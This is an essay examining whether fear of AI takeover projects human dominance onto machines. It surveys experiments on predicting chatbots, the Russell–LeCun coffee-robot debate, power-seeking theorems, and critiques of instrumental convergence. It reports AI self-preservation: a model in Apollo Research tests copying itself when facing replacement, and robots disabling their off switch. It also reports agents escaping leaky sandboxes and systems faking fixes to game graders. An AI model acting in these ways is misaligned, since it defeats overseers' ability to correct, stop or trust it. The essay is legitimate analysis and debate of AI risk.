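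In the maths experiments in *Human Learning about AI*, participants expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, although its actual success rate hardly changed with human difficulty. For every extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance that ChatGPT would solve it by 0.32 points. This was about half the drop of about 0.65 points in their estimates for a randomly chosen person.

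Expecting AI to be like people can also make users reject a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers contained mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were bizarre, such as answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but the bizarre ones reduced trust by about 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the bizarre answers chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. A person who made such odd mistakes would probably be a poor adviser, but most of Dewey's answers are very useful.

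### From small bets to an AI's aims

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the chatbot chose on a user's behalf, and its instructions described it as a helpful assistant. Expecting it to choose as a user would is therefore partly expecting it to do its job well. Many of the most serious worries about AI concern systems that pursue their own aims, and the researchers did not ask what people think such a system would want.

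The finding is still relevant to misalignment, which includes cases where an AI sincerely tries to serve its users but misunderstands what they want. Participants who failed to notice how differently GPT-4o gambled and shared might also fail to notice more serious differences.

It is unclear whether people would project more or less onto a very advanced system. He and colleagues suggest that people may project by default when a prediction is difficult. If so, they should project more onto a mysterious new system. But they might also find such a system too alien to judge by comparison with themselves.

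Some evidence suggests that people do allow for differences between AI and humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in groups of three, in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A low guess usually means that a player expects the others to reason through several steps. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, although both chatbots guessed 50. Students who guessed zero against the chatbots said they expected the chatbots to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

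Pure projection would not produce this gap, but everyone played against people before playing against the chatbots, so some may have understood the game better by then. In a similar game, He and colleagues' participants showed almost no such effect, predicting 48.6 for the AI after choosing 50.7 themselves. The students may have thought harder about what kind of opponent the AI was because they were trying to beat it, while He and colleagues' participants only had to predict its guess.

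People can also expect an AI to act as a human would and still disapprove when it does. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in different ways. They gave lower ratings when a language model had decided for a person than when the person had decided directly, although the most common response did not change. Asking people only whether they approve of an AI's behaviour therefore cannot show what they expect it to do.

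Researchers could come closer to testing what people assume about an AI's aims while still using questions that have right answers. They might describe a test in which an AI can hide a mistake from its user, ask participants whether they would hide it themselves, and pay them for accurately predicting how often a particular model hid it. If participants who would admit the mistake expected more honesty from the same model than those who wouldn't, that would show self-projection on a matter relevant to safety.

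### When projection makes AI look worse

Anthropomorphic projection leads people to expect AI to behave more like an ordinary human than it does. They expect too little of a machine that behaves better than people and too much of one that behaves worse. The experiment by He and colleagues showed both errors. GPT-4o gave strangers far more than people did, and participants underestimated its generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated only 10% of the time, but participants expected about 51%.

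Self-projection also made some people expect worse of the AI than others did. The reported estimates imply that participants who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma expected the AI to cooperate about 58% of the time, while those who defected expected about 43%. The defectors' estimate was more accurate for GPT-4o, but it would have been less accurate than the cooperators' if the chatbot had been GPT-4o-mini, which cooperated 93% of the time. The defectors were not necessarily ruthless, since some may have noticed that defecting always earns 10 tokens more and expected a computer to notice it too.

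A person can also be kind herself but believe that most others are ruthless, and some critics say that people who fear an AI takeover project a dark view of humanity. The formula assumes that everyone knows the true human average, but it is easy to see what happens if they don't. Suppose people would exploit a weaker party in 40% of cases when they could get away with it, and an AI would do so in 20%. A woman with a *ρ* of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.3 would do it in 10% of cases. If she knew the human average, she would predict 22% for the AI:

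0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × (20 − 40) = 4 + 24 − 6 = 22

If she instead believes that people would do it in 70% of cases, the middle term rises from 24 to 42 and her prediction becomes 40%, twice the true rate. Her low opinion of people has made her more afraid of the machine, even though it behaves better than they do.

Participants in these experiments did not generally hold this view. When they predicted other people's choices, they were almost exactly right about cooperation and slightly too optimistic about gifts. But only a few cents were at stake, and people who trust strangers with that amount may not trust them with power.

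People may also see a machine as more like themselves when it is friendly. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how a chatbot behaved toward 115 people. Those who tried different levels of warmth rated it about one point more similar to themselves, on a seven-point scale, when it was very warm than when it was cold. If people project their own aims more onto things that seem similar to them, a warm chatbot would reassure a kind user about its aims and might worry an unscrupulous one. Kadambi and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the chatbot would do, so they could not test this.

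A study could best test whether projection raises fear of AI by asking the same people how often they would exploit someone weaker, how often they think others would, and how likely they think a specified AI system is to do so. The answers would show whether people who expect more exploitation from other people also expect more from AI, and whether that link holds among people who know the same amount about how the system works.

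## Is the fear of an AI takeover a projection of human dominance?

Some critics argue that people who fear an AI takeover are attributing a human appetite for power to machines. In the best-known version of this argument, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He sees intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got some of their goals from natural selection, which rewarded those who beat their rivals, but engineers don't have to give such goals to a machine. Pinker found it telling that few people who predict an AI catastrophe imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

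Four years later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker suggested that people fear a more intelligent AI would treat us as humans have treated less intelligent animals, which they tamed or exterminated, and as technologically advanced societies have treated others, which they enslaved. He replied that this confuses intelligence with motivation.

Pinker treated accidental harm as a separate worry. An AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town because nobody had told it to care about the people there. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. The second objection conflicts with his own point that being smart is not the same as wanting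 something. By that reasoning, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still not want to do it.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the evolution of violent, social primates. If we had descended from orangutans, which live largely alone, we might not see a connection. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador therefore suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

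These animals show that an intelligent creature need not seek dominance, but an intelligent machine might still seek power for reasons that don't apply to elephants.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several leading AI researchers argued about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected first, citing instrumental convergence to argue that even an AI that only had to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down.

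Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a toy example of this. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human can switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off, the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves its button alone and 100% of the time when it presses it, so pressing it is the best plan. Russell stressed that this robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

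Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun for a response. LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would also have to be incompetent not to have a way of adding safeguards later.
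4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person can die from a virus that has no intelligence at all.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

Zador doubted that attacking the human was the best plan. People might retaliate, and if there were a 5% chance that they would destroy the robot before it fetched the coffee, pressing the button would lower its chance of success to 95%. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have gentler options, he argued, such as putting an impenetrable barrier around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

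LeCun thought simple terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour. In the example, the robot would leave the human alone if the penalty for harming a person were more than a hundredth of the value it placed on the coffee. He compared building a robot without such a term to building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, likewise asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share our values.

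Russell said that companies put the wrong objectives into their systems all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun thought it showed that people notice bad side effects and correct them.

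By this stage hardly anyone was discussing projection. LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives. That claim is about engineers, and it would be just as relevant if no human had ever wanted to dominate another. LeCun eventually said that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. He added that as AI systems and companies grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

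Zador returned to projection once. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. People think of killing, he said, because it is one of the main solutions humans default to. This charge is more careful than the original one, because Zador grants that a machine could have a reason to attack and argues that human psychology makes us exaggerate how often attacking would be the best plan.

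*Review of debate on instrumental convergence* argues that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the real world and the objectives an AI might have. Russell's example cannot answer that question because it concerns an imaginary world with one robot and one button.

### What Pinker and LeCun say now

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which is no longer true. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents gave him no concern about AI wiping out humanity. He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, but the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

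This explanation rules out an alpha-male machine, but it fits Russell's robot, which also causes harm by doing what someone asked. It also poses a problem for LeCun's second and third replies, because in 2019 he trusted engineers not to leave out obvious safeguards, and he now says that a leading AI company left them out. He can still reply that such failures are "totally preventable" and that nobody would be so careless with a far more dangerous system. But that is a prediction about how companies will behave, and this incident is evidence against it.

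*Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* shows that Pinker was still writing about an "alpha-male lust for domination" in 2022, and commenters complained that he had missed the argument from incentives. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), Pinker called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a debate. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

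Alexander also coauthored *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which everyone dies. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with that ending. The AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. The passage may be far-fetched, but the alpha-male charge does not apply to this AI, because it kills people for being in its way and shows no wish to rule them.

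Pinker also objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observing and experimenting. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be even more intelligent. He adds that Pinker has underestimated progress since 2019.

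In 2015, Pinker was reassuring about AI partly because he expected slow progress to leave "plenty of time" for humans to test and adjust each new system. Since then, as Alexander notes, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix a bad objective, though it does not give a machine any desire for power.

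### The charge as a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of the psychological process that produced it. Pinker, LeCun and Zador did not set out their charge in numbered steps, but it could run like this:

1. People expect an AI takeover because they assume that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate them.
2. They assume this because humans often want to dominate, and they project human motives onto machines.
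3. Humans have this drive because of natural selection, which did not shape AI systems.
4. People would therefore expect AI to want dominance whether or not it was going to seek power.
5. A belief is unjustified if it rests entirely on a process that would produce it whether or not it were true.
6. So the belief that AI will take over is unjustified.

The argument works against some people, such as those whose only reason for expecting a takeover is that clever creatures have always pushed others around. If they accept premises 2 to 5, they lose that reason and should fall back on whatever estimate their other evidence supports. They should not drop their estimate to zero, because the argument shows only that their feeling about machines is worthless as evidence, not that machines will be harmless.

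For someone who has other reasons, it removes only part of the estimate. Suppose a woman would have put the chance of a takeover at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before she thought about the subject. A gut feeling that clever machines will want to rule triples her odds, and an argument like Russell's doubles them again:

odds with both = (1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 2 = 6 ÷ 19, or a probability of 24%

odds with the argument alone = (1 ÷ 19) × 2 = 2 ÷ 19, or a probability of about 10%

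When she realises that the gut feeling was projection, she should lower her estimate from 24% to about 10%. A critic would have to find a fault in Russell's argument to bring her estimate back to 5%.

Premise 1 is false for Russell, and probably for most researchers who worry about AI's incentives. It is unclear whether it is true for the public. The experiments that measured projection used small bets, gifts and games, and people often expected a chatbot to be more cooperative than it was. These experiments did not test whether people fear a takeover because they project a drive for power onto AI.

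Premise 4 is also weaker than it was in 2015, because today's language models learn from human writing. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes LeCun as saying that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. A model that has learned from many accounts of coups and office politics might imitate a grab for power without having evolved any desire for it. If so, human behaviour is some evidence of what the model might do, and using it as a guide is not simply a mistake.

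A critic could follow Zador and argue that projection may distort how people apply the incentive argument. Even if the logic is sound, someone has to estimate how often real machines will be in the position of the coffee robot, and a person who sees rivals everywhere may estimate badly. This version of the charge is harder to dismiss. It gives a reason to check those estimates, ideally against the behaviour of real systems, but does not show that they are too high.

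### The obedient assistant

LeCun's own picture of AI also borrows from human psychology. In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes his remark that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than they are. He asked why people should feel threatened if they lead machines smarter than themselves. Humans, he wrote, evolved drives for both dominance and submission, and AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit". He compared AI to staff again in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he expected it to work like "a staff of diligent research assistants" and said that "we will still be their boss".

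The debunking argument also applies to this picture if we replace "dominate" with "submit". By LeCun's account, submission is a product of human evolution too, so a machine that did not evolve has no more reason to obey than to rebel. Someone who feels safe because clever employees usually follow orders is also projecting. Employees want their wages, fear the law and have consciences, and one employee is rarely more powerful than everyone else in the organisation. Even so, generals who have served a president loyally for years sometimes stage a coup.

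LeCun has a good answer: he is describing a design, not a natural tendency. In the post from early 2026, he says engineers should build AI systems that can pursue only the goals we give them and must respect safety limits. If that works, evolution is irrelevant, including when LeCun uses it to argue that machines won't seek dominance. His argument then depends on whether engineers can build such a system. He also says that current language models do not have this design, so his reassurance about obedient machines does not apply to them.

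Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned against both mistakes in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He recalled old science fiction magazine covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky thought people made the same error when they predicted an AI's behaviour from its intelligence alone.

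Yudkowsky showed that AI can look either dangerous or benign if people assume it would choose to do what it could do. One such argument is that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it. Another is that a powerful AI could invent medicines that save millions of lives, so we should build it. Yudkowsky, one of the leading people warning about AI risk, therefore made Pinker's point about intelligence and motivation years before Pinker did, but he drew the opposite lesson. He concluded that because intelligence does not guarantee good aims, people have to work out how to give AI those aims.

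### Signing apes and scheming machines

The charge can also apply to scientists who study AI systems for signs of scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this research to the ape language research of the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been naming some water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences. After studying recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to prompts from his teachers.

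Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They see the same dangers in research on AI scheming.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, gives two examples of how stories about AI can leave out the prompts. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, faced with a puzzle meant to keep out robots, hired a human to solve it and claimed to be visually impaired. His account leaves out that researchers had told the model to hire a person and had given it a false name, a credit card and an account on the hiring site. The essay also got some details wrong, and the magazine later corrected its description of how humans had guided the model.

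The other example came from Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award. He told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and said, "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because "nothing else matters". They then gave it a company email announcing its replacement and explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a document from Anthropic about its Claude 4 models.

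The story is weak evidence that a machine fears death, comparable to the evidence from Washoe's swan. But when the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he gave Russell's argument that an intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The instruction to pursue a goal at all costs doesn't refute this argument, which assumes that someone has given the system a goal.

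How forceful the instruction has to be matters more. Apollo's paper on the tests, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), also reported rare cases in which models schemed when given a goal but not strongly pushed to pursue it. Comparing how often models scheme with and without that push is the kind of control that the early ape studies lacked.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in the essay that humans do not behave as Hinton's argument predicts. A person who goes to fetch coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent will act this way, but it is a poor guide to what an AI would do. People have friends, other plans and a sense of proportion, and we can't assume that a machine has them too without again projecting human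 traits onto it.

The essay also cites Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who thinks that a system can care about survival only if it has to keep working to maintain itself, as a living body does. A language model's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. He may be right about caring, but Russell's robot presses the button without caring about its survival.

For the same reason, the comparison with apes has limits. Researchers wanted to know whether the chimpanzee Nim understood language, so they would have failed if he merely copied his teachers. The danger from an AI system depends on what it does. Mitchell herself said that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

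### Explaining believers instead of their beliefs

In 2026, some sceptics attributed worry about AI to the traits of the people who worry. LeCun told Forlini that followers of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, suffer from "paranoia". Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the worried young people at AI companies are naive, have never done engineering work and can feel virtuous by resigning. Alexander accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people like Alexander fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. The accusation puzzled Pinker, who replied that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

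These explanations sometimes conflict. The *Quanta* essay suggests that companies tell frightening stories because fear is good advertising, while LeCun calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Such explanations are also easy to invent. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, answers the charge that people in Silicon Valley imagine AI as a monster in their own image. It applies the same method to black holes, suggesting that star physicists imagine stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves help science departments take resources from the humanities, yet black holes exist. One could as easily say that LeCun plays down the danger of AI because he runs an AI company, or that Pinker does so because he has written books about human progress, but neither explanation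 would show whether they are right.

Bengio's change of mind is hard to explain as projection. In 2019 he took a position between Russell's and LeCun's, and thought it reasonable to hope that people would solve the problem. By November 2026 he was warning, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), that society isn't ready for what is coming. He had the same human drive for dominance both times, so something else must have changed his mind.

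## Does the case for misalignment depend on hostile AI?

The argument from incentives, illustrated by Russell's coffee robot, does not depend on AI being hostile. It could be right even if most people's fear of a takeover comes from projecting human dominance onto AI.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early version of the case for misalignment, arguing that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take care to prevent it. He expected almost all advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing their goals. He called these tendencies "drives", but a system need not have feelings to have them. For example, a system that has to translate every book in a library will translate more of them if it has more computers, and none if someone reprograms it to write recipes, so it has a reason to get the computers and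 to keep its programming. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as systems that would want to change their own goals.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, built the argument on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A system could outthink every living mathematician and care only about the number of leaves in a park. The second thesis, instrumental convergence, applies even to goals as odd as that one.

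Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom was also wary of reading human motives into machines, and one of the first headings in his paper is "Avoiding anthropomorphism".

*The domain of orthogonality* raises the objection that if anyone who grasps a moral truth will want to act on it, a very intelligent system would discover that cruelty is wrong and avoid it. Many combinations of intelligence and goals would then be impossible. Counting on this would be risky, because a con artist can often explain exactly why fraud is wrong.

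A post titled *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends the narrower thesis that if people can build AI with human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. This seems hard to deny, but it concerns only which goals are possible, so we can infer very little from it about which goals AI will actually have.

### Three outcomes out of four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument about means mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They noted that LeCun, Zador, Pinker and others had attributed the worry to anthropomorphism, so they studied a model that contains no human psychology.

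A small case shows how the reasoning works. An agent can end up in one of four outcomes. In three of them, A, B and C, it does something, and in the fourth it is off for good. If it lets people switch it off, it stays off. If it stays on, it can choose A, B or C. Suppose each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent ranks highest:

chance that staying on serves the agent best = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

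The agent bears no ill will toward the people at the switch.

The result holds for any four different rewards. Suppose the agent's goal assigns 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four outcomes in some order. Being off gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues used this kind of rearrangement to define what "most" goals favour.

Staying on is an advantage because the agent can then choose between A, B and C. If chance picked one of them instead, the agent would compare the reward for being off with the average of the other three rewards. With the same four numbers, being off would be better whenever its reward was 10 or 7, which is half the time.

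Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent can do on average across those goals. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, then in the small case:

power when off = average reward of one outcome = 1/2

power when on = average of the best of three rewards = 3/4

The advantage grows with the number of options. With 1,000 outcomes, staying on would be best for 99.9% of rankings. Turner and colleagues describe a moment in the video game Pac-Man when moving left means running into a ghost and dying, while moving any other way leaves thousands of end states open. Under most arbitrary scoring rules, it would still be best not to die immediately.

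The mathematics also predicts some behaviour that looks considerate. A robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, even if it doesn't care about the vase or its owner, because breaking the vase permanently removes some of the robot's options.

### Goals are not drawn from a hat

The theorems apply to agents that always make the best possible choice for their goal, in a simplified world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They also say they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. An agent that keeps itself running to solve crossword puzzles might harm nobody.

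A more serious limitation is that designers do not choose goals at random. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training gives the agent a goal under which it lets people switch it off. Otherwise, its goal is as random as in the small case:

chance that the agent has reason to stay on = 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%

If training succeeds only half the time, the figure is 37.5%. The theorem helps support the 75%, but it can't show how often training succeeds, which is what LeCun and Russell disagreed about. Turner and colleagues similarly say that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

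Turner has since extended the theorems to agents that aren't optimal, including some that settle for an outcome that is good enough, so the argument depends less on the assumption of optimality. Suppose the agent in the small case accepts any reward of at least 5 and picks at random among the outcomes that qualify. Only the outcomes worth 10 and 7 qualify. Being off is one of these two in half of cases, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it ends up off in a quarter of cases and on in three quarters, as before.

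But an agent that chose among the four outcomes at random would also stay on 75% of the time, and nobody would call it power-seeking. It would have no reason to look for a way around someone who blocked it. An agent that is good at reaching a particular outcome would have a reason, and the danger comes from that combination of a goal and the skill to pursue it.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

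Some philosophers accept that power is useful for many goals but doubt that much follows from this. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with random desires. He found that such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He found no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

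Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not irrational to stop pursuing it. Even if they are right, an agent may still choose to keep its goals. A father offered a pill that would make him stop caring about his daughter would probably refuse it, because he cares about her now and can foresee what would happen to her. An AI system that could foresee the results of a change to its goals might refuse it for the same reason.

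In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that these arguments also need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. If anything that even slightly raises the chance of success counts, then many things promote almost every goal, but an agent may have little reason to pursue most of them.

The most detailed criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that humanity will permanently lose control of its future if they succeed. Gallow also distinguishes between power being useful and agents seeking it, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains.

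Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI agents will lack such values or give them very little weight.

The case for catastrophe requires more than some degree of misalignment in AI systems. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to mind human disempowerment far less than it should, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh everything people care about.

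Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. One agent got a reward when it could see few dry tomato plants, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys but learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks these cases tell us little about advanced AI because the systems were so simple, whereas language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would act like the machine in a scenario of Russell's, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. GPT-4o refused and explained why that would be wrong.

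This is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to take every instruction literally. But it shows that GPT-4o can recognise an atrocity, not what an agent would do during a long task with few people watching. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so a chatbot would probably refuse whatever its aims were. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a system can also understand people's goals without sharing them.

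Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot tell which of its options would give it more power. For example, whether a seat in parliament or a fast boat gives someone more power depends on whether they want to change the law or cross an ocean. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because such power would serve nearly any goal.

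Thorstad would answer that most people would not want to rule the world even if they could. His own values show that an agent can have good reasons not to seek power. The incentive argument would be much weaker if training reliably gave AI systems values like his.

### Learning to please the grader

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave an argument that assumes neither random goals nor perfect agents. This method trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that such training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals people intended.

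Suppose a system can either try to repair a faulty program or write something that only looks like a repair, and it earns one point for each answer graders accept. On an easy task, a real attempt works 95% of the time, while graders accept a fake 30% of the time. Real attempts score higher, so training strengthens them. On a hard task, a real attempt works only 40% of the time, and the graders, who also find the task hard, accept a fake 60% of the time. Faking now scores higher, so training strengthens it, even if the system has no hostility toward the graders.

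The developers can respond by taking points away when graders catch a fake. On the hard task, the graders catch 40% of fakes, so a penalty of half a point makes faking no better than honest work:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

If they caught only 10%, the penalty would have to be five points:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

A penalty also affects only the fakes that graders notice, so it may train a system to fake more convincingly. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano still said that better graders and fixes for gamed rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

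Christiano told the Toronto audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. He also called the danger an "AI accident", a term people don't usually use for an attack by an enemy.

A faked repair does not by itself show that a system would attempt a takeover. One possible connection is that a system that aims at high scores could score best by controlling the grading, which would give it a reason to gain power over the graders. This is instrumental convergence applied to a particular goal, so Thorstad can again ask why the system would go that far. It is also uncertain whether training on scores produces a system that aims at scores. It may instead produce a collection of habits, some dishonest, with no plan behind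 them.

The argument from training relies on something developers already do, which is reward AI systems for scores. It therefore avoids a common objection to the small case, that no developer would give an AI system an arbitrary goal.

### How a mood could affect six premises

People who rely on the incentive argument still have to decide how likely its premises are, and group psychology could influence them there. Thorstad sets out a well-known version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

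1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

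In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so a reader can multiply the six probabilities. Someone who gives each premise 80% arrives at about 26%, while someone who gives each 70% arrives at about 12%. A vague feeling that moved every answer by ten percentage points would therefore more than double the final estimate or cut it by more than half, and the person might not notice a problem with any single answer.

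Different biases could affect how people judge different premises. A person who takes pride in human reasoning might underestimate the probability of the first premise, while a person who feels threatened by AI might overestimate that of the fourth. Someone who sees AI systems as all alike might overestimate the probability of the fifth by assuming that they would all take the same side, when some might help people stop the others. These effects could partly cancel out.

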